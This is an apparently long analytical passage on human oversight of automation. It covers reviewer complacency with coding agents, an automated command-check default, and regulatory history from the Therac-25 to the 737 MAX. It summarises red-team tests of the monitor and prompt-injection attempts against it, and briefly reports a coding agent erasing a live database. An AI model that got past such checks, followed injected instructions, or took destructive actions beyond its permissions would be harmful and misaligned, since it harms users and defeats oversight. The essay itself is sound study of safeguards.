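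Reviewing code afterwards also has problems. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this in a laboratory with 36 people with at least basic Python skills. An agent wrote code for them that sometimes contained a defect the supplied tests did not catch. Participants were explicitly told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

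In the first round, participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 in the second round. The feedback may have helped, but so may practice. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks in which they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), so review time may be a better indicator of review quality than the reviewer's confidence.

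### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent requires attention, knowledge of the work and a readiness to doubt plausible answers. Approving a long series of requests wears down the supervisor's attention. Leaving the programming to the agent also erodes the supervisor's knowledge, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

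Mitchell and colleagues describe the risk of a feedback loop. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate their models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened with coding agents, but it is plausible because earlier research has found that people prefer chatbots that agree with them.

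The short-term part of the argument has good support, since the testers did much worse after 50 prompts. The claim that skills decay over months rests mostly on research in other fields and on people's accounts of their own experience. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden defects, but with only 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate loss of skill among frequent users. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects, while beginners fixed 17 percent. This suggests that if agents eventually erode people's programming skills, they will also make people worse at supervising them.

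Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for agent developers and the organisations that use agents, including scheduled breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and grouping related actions so that a person reviews them together. Organisations could also plant known errors and send anyone who misses them for a break or more training.

The tester study gives a rough idea of how much some of these measures could help. Breaks might keep people catching dangerous commands at their early rate of about 17 percent, but they would still miss five in six. Planted errors would measure performance well, but at the rates Anthropic observed, nearly everybody would fail the first test, and a company can't retrain its whole staff every week. Noticing a failure may also have only a brief effect. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed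 visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task had come in between. These small samples suggest that a single success can be enough to make people relax again.

Grouping actions looks more promising because reviewing a set of related changes at a natural pause is closer to judging a plan, which developers evidently do with some care. Grouping works only for actions that the developer can still reverse at the time of review.

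Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. This is difficult when a developer works alone, because the person who wants the task finished is also the only safeguard. Separate reviewers might instead find the work repetitive and be unable to tell whether their corrections change anything. This happened to eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*). Improvements to the interface helped with the boredom, but the uncertainty remained.

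### Who checks the automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. For most of these users, software now makes the routine decisions that a person used to make.

One objection is that the software also needs a supervisor, because it let through 11 percent of the planted commands. The programmer Simon Willison stressed this figure in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), his commentary on Anthropic's announcement. He agreed that the software was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

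The check has had some outside testing, though Anthropic arranged it and published the results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The check also improved on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7 percent is not an estimate of how often the check fails in ordinary use.

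Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only about 0.09 percent succeeded against the same models with permissions bypassed and no additional safeguards, so the test could show very little about how much auto mode's check helps. Ten runs of one scenario are also much alike. If the sample is counted as 72 scenarios rather than 720 attempts, the result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4 percent of similar scenarios.

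An automated check can also expose every developer who relies on it to the same blind spot, which may remain until somebody notices the damage. When a thousand tired developers review commands themselves, their lapses are scattered. Because the agent and the check come from the same company, they may also share weaknesses, a milder version of the Therac-25's problem.

If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for manual approval. The developer may have been doing something else for an hour by then, and has to work out what the agent was trying to do and why the check blocked it. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, though, the developer usually has time for this, because the agent can wait.

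None of this justifies returning to constant prompts, since the person missed almost everything that the check missed. People are better placed to supervise the check than to approve each action. They can plant dangerous commands to measure how often it fails, review a sample of what it allowed and blocked, and investigate incidents without a task waiting for them. This supervision requires records, but only 20 percent of Wu's respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

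The check also has some firmer rules, which a user can get past only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. These rules work like hard stops, but only when the check recognises that an action is forbidden.

### A written instruction and a separate database

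Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. In a well-known failure in 2025, a coding agent with such access, from the software company Replit, erased a live database of real records. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the case among the irreversible errors that make oversight of agents necessary.

A developer might write "never change the live database" in the agent's instructions to prevent such an accident. The model will probably comply most of the time, but it processes the instruction as text, along with the task, the code and the error messages, and the instruction cannot block a deletion command if the model produces one. Such instructions therefore belong at the bottom of the order of precedence, with signs and procedures. An automated check would probably catch the command, which a person answering a permission prompt might miss.

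A developer can instead separate test data from live data by giving the agent a copy of the database and a password that opens only the copy. If the agent issues the same deletion command, it destroys only the copy, which the developer can replace. The live database is safe even if the model didn't follow the instruction, the developer didn't read the prompt and the check didn't recognise the danger. Fitts and colleagues wanted this kind of protection for air traffic control.

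If the live password is also stored where the agent can read it, protection once again depends on the agent following its instructions. Setting up a realistic copy takes work, and personal records may need to be disguised first. Using a copy also protects only against harm to the live data, and the agent could still write bad code that a developer later installs.

Someone eventually has to change the live system, and a person can usefully approve that step because it is rare and easy to recognise, and the developer can test the change on the copy first. Among Wu's respondents, 65 percent wanted the agent to stop and check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Anthropic also still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

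## Why most of these principles stay advisory

The standard for AI agents only recommends human approval, while EU law will oblige banks to have someone oversee their credit-scoring systems. Legal force and technical enforcement don't always go together, as a comparison of the main cases shows:

| Case | Written principle | Legal force | What the technology prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
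| Therac-25, until 1987 | An interlock independent of the software should check the turntable | Canada's regulator requested it in 1985; US law did not require it | Only what the software's own checks caught | Six massive overdoses |
| Nuclear control rooms | Designs should follow current human factors principles | Binding; the detailed guide is advisory, but applicants must justify departures | Little, since most requirements concern information; some designs shut down automatically | Too few new plants to judge |
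| Boeing 737 MAX, until 2019 | Designers should allow for how pilots respond to failures | General rules binding, methods of compliance advisory | Nothing stopped MCAS from acting on one faulty sensor | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| Uber test car, 2018 | The operator should watch the road | Binding on the operator in part; safety assessment voluntary for Uber | Little, since Volvo's automatic braking was off | One death |
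| Partly automated cars in the US | Cars should check effectively that drivers are engaged | Advisory | Varies by maker; drivers can ignore many warnings | Fatal crashes in 2016 and 2024 |
| US trains | Equipment should stop a train if its driver doesn't | Advisory until 2008, then binding | Since 2020, speeding and passing stop signals on the required routes | More than 300 preventable deaths since 1969 |
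| Drug alerts | Software should warn of dangerous prescriptions | Largely exempt from US device rules | Ordinary alerts prevent nothing; hard stops block the order | Clinicians override most alerts; one hard stop worked but delayed some treatment |
| Automated decisions in the EU | A person should be able to understand and override the system | GDPR binding now, AI Act duties from December 2027 | Nothing | Low SCHUFA scores led to refusal "in almost all cases" |
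| AI coding agents | A person should be able to refuse an action | Advisory | Commands wait for a key press, or an automated check blocks them | Testers stopped 14 percent of planted dangerous commands, the check 89 percent |

The railways, the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX all eventually had technical safeguards backed by legal requirements. The EU's rules are binding on companies but do not make any wrong decision impossible. Anthropic made its automated check the default, though no law required it. There are several plausible explanations for why so many safeguards remain optional, but each fits some of these cases badly.

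### Nobody can measure attention directly

A regulator can't require attention the way it can require a guard on a press, because steering sensors, cameras and approval prompts detect only rough signs of attention. If a law required torque on the steering wheel, drivers could comply by hanging a weight on it, and carmakers would have less reason to install anything better. This is a sensible reason for caution, and it explains fairly well why the rules on coding agents and "meaningful" human review are weak.

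The difficulty of measuring attention is a better explanation for a poor rule than for the lack of one. The European Union made gaze monitoring compulsory even though cameras can't detect attention. The explanation also doesn't fit the Therac-25 or the railways, where the dangerous condition was physical. Engineers can easily measure a turntable's position or a train's speed, yet American railways went nearly four decades after the Darien collision without a general requirement to stop trains automatically.

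A regulator could also measure results instead. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a framework that judges oversight by whether it makes harm from a system less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways for a person to achieve this:

- **Handover:** taking control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- **Error detection:** recognising bad outputs and deciding whether to override them.
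- **Synergy:** correcting bad outputs and leaving good ones alone, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either alone.

If a law requires "effective" oversight without specifying how to measure it, a company can report whichever figure looks best. In Skitka's flight experiment, students with the aid handled slightly more events correctly (89 of 100) than the aid alone (88) or students without it (84), which counts as synergy. But the same students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, so they were very poor at detecting errors.

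Gaube and colleagues also distinguish overseeing single outputs from overseeing a system's performance over time or its legal compliance. With software that checks brain scans for bleeding, a radiologist might correct one patient's report, a developer might check whether accuracy is drifting, and a compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand retraining. Nobody adequately monitored the Therac-25's performance over time.

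The framework's definition requires risks to be "sufficiently" mitigated, so somebody has to decide how many missed errors are acceptable. That decision depends on values as well as evidence, and a regulator may find it easier to require a trained overseer than to set a limit on missed errors.

### Good design depends on context

Standards writers have good reasons to use "should". A permission prompt can help a developer at a desk but only stalls an agent that runs overnight. Blocking a drug combination may save one patient and harm another. A rule that fixed the layout of a control panel would soon be out of date.

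Differences in context are a good reason to let designers choose their methods, but not to exempt them from any duty. The nuclear rule on control rooms is binding but leaves the method open, and other regulators could do the same for hospital software or credit scoring if they had staff who could judge the evidence. Some hazards also hardly depend on context. For example, no patient benefits from the Therac-25's strongest beam without the target and filter in place.

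Article 14 of the EU's AI Act allows for different contexts by being very general, but it is still binding. Differences in context therefore explain why a principle is worded vaguely better than they explain why it lacks legal force.

### Who pays for a bad design

Safeguards cost money, and the people who pay for them often aren't the people they protect. *The Organizational Context of Human Factors* (Perrow, 1982), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, used this to explain why designers neglect operators. Perrow blamed the neglect less on designers' ignorance or contempt than on what top managers rewarded. Those managers seldom suffered from a bad design. Operators did, but when they complained, everyone else thought they were making excuses. The managers might hear about the problem only after they had awarded the next contract.

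His worst example was a steam propulsion system on about 100 US Navy ships. It ran at twice the pressure of the old one, and a leak could kill a sailor who walked past without seeing it. Six people ran the system from several decks, using hundreds of gauges and even more valves, some of them mislabelled or out of reach. The ships had 37 serious boiler explosions in five years. No human factors engineers had worked on the design. Navy officers usually changed jobs every two or three years, even in procurement, so those who approved a system had often moved on before anyone used it.

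Designers and operators also value different things. A designer likes equipment that is new, compact and cheap to build, with standard off-the-shelf gauges. An operator wants proven equipment, easy access, and controls that are hard to confuse. Perrow cites a moon flight on which ground controllers three times gave wrong readings that could have been disastrous, because three identical clocks stood close together.

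Perrow expected aircraft makers to do better because their customers can buy elsewhere, independent investigators examine crashes, and people can sue. His positive example was Boeing, where a sizeable human factors team had worked on the 757 and 767 flight decks from the start. The designers he spoke to were pleased with it.

The 737 MAX does not fit this account well. Boeing faced competitors, investigators and lawsuits, but it relied on a pilot response that it had not fully tested. Such pressure may come mainly from accidents, which is too late for a new design whose faults nobody has discovered. A company that expects pilots to prevent a crash will also see little financial risk in the design.

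Cost also works differently in some of the other cases. The FRA estimated that positive train control would cost at least 13 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. An agency that weighed everyone's interests equally could also have left it optional, so its advisory status doesn't show that railways were shifting costs onto passengers. Anthropic had a commercial reason to build an automated check, because fewer interruptions make its product more useful, and companies may not need a law to adopt a safeguard that customers already want.

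Companies have a strong reason to fight a rule that imposes large costs on them. In November 2000, OSHA issued a binding ergonomics rule aimed at injuries from strain and repetitive work. Employers would have had to pay for the changes, and business groups opposed it. In March 2001, Congress overturned the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities in both houses, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution. The Act also prevents an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule unless a later law authorises it.

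This fits the explanation based on cost, but opponents also complained that the rule was vague, so we can't tell from this episode how much was due to cost and how much to the difficulty of regulating work that varies so much. Moreover, the rule concerned physical strain, not the supervision of automation.

### Specialists without authority

Perrow also explained why human factors engineers had little influence over design engineers. There were few of them, and they had little discretionary money and few links to other parts of the organisation. They often argued from examples or common sense, while design engineers respected numbers. Colleagues also saw them as defenders of the operators, whom managers tended to blame for failures.

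At Boeing, even a well-regarded team had trouble with a radio receiver for the 767 whose knobs were hard to turn. The designers rejected a specialist's opinion that the knobs were too stiff. The specialist then tested them and found that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn them, but the designers rejected that finding too. They accepted the problem only after the specialist measured the knobs on three other Boeing aircraft and gave a formal presentation. By then, Boeing had ordered the equipment, and people there estimated that the mistake cost about half a million dollars.

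Perrow doubted that written orders to consider human factors would do much except give managers grounds to discipline someone. He preferred informal methods, such as seating human factors specialists near the designers and sending promising design engineers to work with them for a time. He also proposed firmer measures, including requiring a specialist's signature on relevant designs and giving operators anonymous questionnaires. He admitted that most of what he said about managers and designers was conjecture, and that he knew of no systematic evidence.

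Later evidence gives him some support. *Exploring the Social and Organisational Aspects of Human Factors Integration*, by Waterson and Kolose, reports interviews conducted in 2007 with 20 people at a British engineering company that worked on defence projects. Five belonged to its human factors team, and most of the rest were safety or design engineers. Legal and safety requirements made the team's involvement compulsory in many projects. Even so, the team leader said that people sometimes dismissed the work as common sense, and a design engineer described having to "tick the human factors box" when a product was almost ready to manufacture.

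So a duty to consult specialists can bring them in too late to change much. But some safety engineers said they had come to value the team after working with it, and that its standing had risen over the previous three to five years. The improvement came partly from patiently building relationships, which is close to what Perrow recommended.

Waterson and Kolose acknowledge that their sample was small. The human factors team leader also supplied the list of possible interviewees, which may have favoured people on good terms with the team. Interviews also can't show how often the team's advice changed a design.

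Budgets, deadlines and competing goals are also obstacles. *Barriers to the application of Ergonomics/Human Factors in engineering design*, a literature review for Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes managers who won't pay for human factors work if they expect little financial return. Fixed launch dates can also rule it out, and specialists with different goals have to negotiate compromises. In a US survey described in the National Academies' *Characteristics and Utilization of Human Factors Specialists*, 74 percent of human factors specialists worked for businesses, so many may have to criticise their own employer's designs.

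Lack of authority is a good explanation for the NTSB, which knows a great deal about inattentive drivers but can only make recommendations. It doesn't explain the FAA's case, because the agency could have refused to certify the 737 MAX and its own researchers had long known that simultaneous alerts could confuse a crew.

### What hospitals recommend after an accident

When a patient suffers serious harm, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, an inquiry into why it happened and how to prevent it happening again. The investigators can recommend an engineered safeguard without waiting for a regulator to require one, so their choices give some idea of what organisations do when the law leaves the decision to them.

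Safety specialists grade the recommendations with a ranking much like the order of precedence. *Using the Hierarchy of Intervention Effectiveness to Improve the Quality of Recommendations* (Lan et al., 2025) ranks automation and forcing functions, which stop a person from taking the wrong action, above training, rules, reminders and double checks. CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, which draws its categories from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes weaker actions as those that rely more on people remembering to do a task correctly, such as having a second person review a dose calculation. By that standard, asking a person to check a machine's answer is also a weak action.

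Most recommendations from incident investigations are weak. Investigators at Hong Kong's public hospitals made 760 recommendations in 214 reports between October 2016 and September 2018, and 82 percent of the recommendations were weak, 15 percent medium and 2 percent strong. Training and education made up 61 percent of the total, and changes to policies or guidelines another 5 percent, even though the investigators had attributed about half of the root causes to the system and slightly fewer to staff behaviour. In a separate set of 302 root cause analyses, training accounted for 20 percent of the 731 proposed solutions and policy reinforcement for 15 percent. Several types of incident in that set recurred despite repeated investigations.

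A hospital can order training within days and at little cost, but it usually can't redesign an infusion pump or rewrite a supplier's software. That may explain the pattern just as well as a lack of interest in stronger measures would. The grades describe types of action, not measured results, so a carefully run double check might prevent more harm than a badly designed lock. The recurring incidents don't prove that the recommendations failed, because there might have been more incidents without them.

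Wolf, Gorman and colleagues describe a seven-hospital system in Virginia that built human factors principles into its reviews to get stronger interventions (*Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action*). The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* advise hospitals to find at least one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause and to use weaker ones as temporary measures where necessary. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, so its advice probably has more influence than most. But CMPA's tool ranks having staff read back critical laboratory results above the weaker actions, so a hospital could follow the Joint Commission's advice and still depend heavily on people remembering what to do.

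### The legal value of having a person present

An organisation may want a person in the loop for legal reasons, even if that person catches few mistakes. Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR or help exempt clinical software from medical device rules, and it helped persuade Wisconsin's highest court to allow the use of COMPAS scores. The person can also take the blame when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

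If an organisation gets these benefits just by having a person in the loop, it has little reason to test how well that person performs. The results might also become evidence against it in a lawsuit. This explains the gaps in the rules on automated decisions and clinical software better than cost does, since testing a few dozen reviewers costs little compared with building most of these systems.

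The explanation that a person is there to take the blame is much less useful in other cases. Trains always had a driver who could be blamed, but Congress eventually required safety equipment anyway. Anthropic published figures showing how little its testers caught and used them to argue for a smaller human role. The legal value of having a person present can also shrink, as it did for lenders when the EU Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA.

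Legislators created much of this value, so they could make it depend on evidence instead. If clinical software qualified for lighter regulation only after a trial with deliberate errors, developers would have a commercial reason to run one.

### When enforcement does harm

Technical enforcement takes a decision away from the operator, who may be right. The Philadelphia hard stop delayed drugs that some patients needed, and a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a collision. The worst example is MCAS, an automatic function meant to keep the aircraft's handling within acceptable limits. It repeatedly overrode pilots who were trying to save the plane.

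Researchers in resilience engineering, which studies how people keep systems working when conditions change, have a more general objection to enforcement. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that their field has wrongly treated variation in how people work as a defect. Designers and managers imagine how a job will go and write procedures to match. The actual work always differs because conditions change and nobody can foresee everything, so operators adapt. If an organisation responds by demanding stricter compliance, it may suppress the adaptations that were keeping the system safe.

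One of their examples comes from Cook and Woods's older study of operating theatres. Hospitals had introduced a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery, but its standard display didn't suit the work. Before each operation, technicians took many steps to label the channels, zero the sensors and call up a particular window. Staff did this so regularly that they called the result the "normal" screen, though the designers had never planned it. If managers had banned the workaround, staff would have had more trouble following rapid changes in blood pressure.

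Hollnagel and Dekker also say that breaking a rule can be safer than following it, especially in unusual situations. That is surely true, but people also adapt in ways that make accidents more likely. Operators who pressed "P" after every Therac-25 malfunction were adapting to a machine that kept stopping, and so are users who approve a coding agent's commands without reading them. Accident investigators mostly see the adaptations that failed, and successful ones rarely get into a report, so neither supporters nor critics of strict rules have a fair count of how often adapting helps or harms.

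Separating limits on the machine from scripts for the person resolves much of the disagreement. A script specifies the steps an operator should take, and can fail when something happens that its author didn't foresee. A limit on the machine rules out a particular dangerous state and leaves the operator free to decide everything else. For example, the Therac-25's turntable interlock did not specify how to treat a patient, and positive train control lets a driver choose any speed below the braking curve. The limits in the redesigned MCAS restrict the software, which gives pilots more freedom to handle an emergency.

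Perrow had proposed something similar in 1982. He wanted designs with more than one route to a goal, steps that operators could reverse, and barriers to keep one failure from disturbing the rest of the system. He thought these features would help operators understand the system better and make failures less dangerous. A coding agent that works on a copy of a database has two of these features, since the developer can replace the copy and a mistake can't reach the live records.

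The distinction is less clear in medicine. The Philadelphia hard stop was formally a limit on software, but ordering a drug is part of treating the patient, so blocking the order amounted to an instruction to the doctor. Such a limit is easier to defend if the blocked action is dangerous in every foreseeable situation and stopping is safe. A block on firing the Therac-25's strongest beam without its target meets both conditions. The block on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic needed exceptions because it met neither.

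The resilience argument is therefore a strong objection to rigid procedures and badly chosen blocks, but not to requiring manufacturers to test their systems with real operators, because such tests would show how people actually work. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves recommend asking workers what obstacles management puts in their way, including "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". A law could require companies to collect and answer such complaints without telling operators what to do.

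### What came before enforcement

Where binding rules or orders led to technical enforcement, people had usually known about the danger for some time. Canada's regulator had asked for a turntable interlock on the Therac-25, and the NTSB had asked for automatic train control, well before the accidents that finally led to their adoption. Between the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA relied on instructions to pilots.

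Three conditions came before enforcement in all three cases. The accidents had been too serious for the public or regulators to ignore. An authority was able and willing to use legal power, whether by declaring the Therac-25 defective, grounding the aircraft or passing a statute. Engineers could define the dangerous state precisely enough for a machine to detect it, such as a turntable in the wrong position, two sensors that disagree, or a train going too fast to stop.

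Deaths have not always led to binding rules. Despite fatal crashes with Autopilot and BlueCruise, NHTSA has not used its power to write an American performance standard for monitoring drivers, perhaps partly because an inattentive driver is harder to define than a speeding train. Other safeguards were introduced without a disaster. The Philadelphia researchers tested their hard stop because studies had shown that the drug combination was dangerous, and Anthropic made its automated check the default after running its own experiment.

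A handful of chosen cases can't establish that these conditions cause enforcement. The Therac-25, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX are famous because they went badly wrong, so any collection of such cases will make accidents look like the usual route to regulation. Such a collection is much less likely to include a manufacturer that installed an interlock before anyone got hurt. The industries also differ in many ways, and any difference between railways and roads might explain why Congress acted on one and not the other.

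A better test would follow many recommended safeguards from the time they were proposed, including those never adopted. Researchers could record how many people had died, what the safeguard would cost, whether a working device existed, and who had the power to require it. The NTSB's recommendations would be a good place to start, because the Board publicly grades the responses to them, including refusals.
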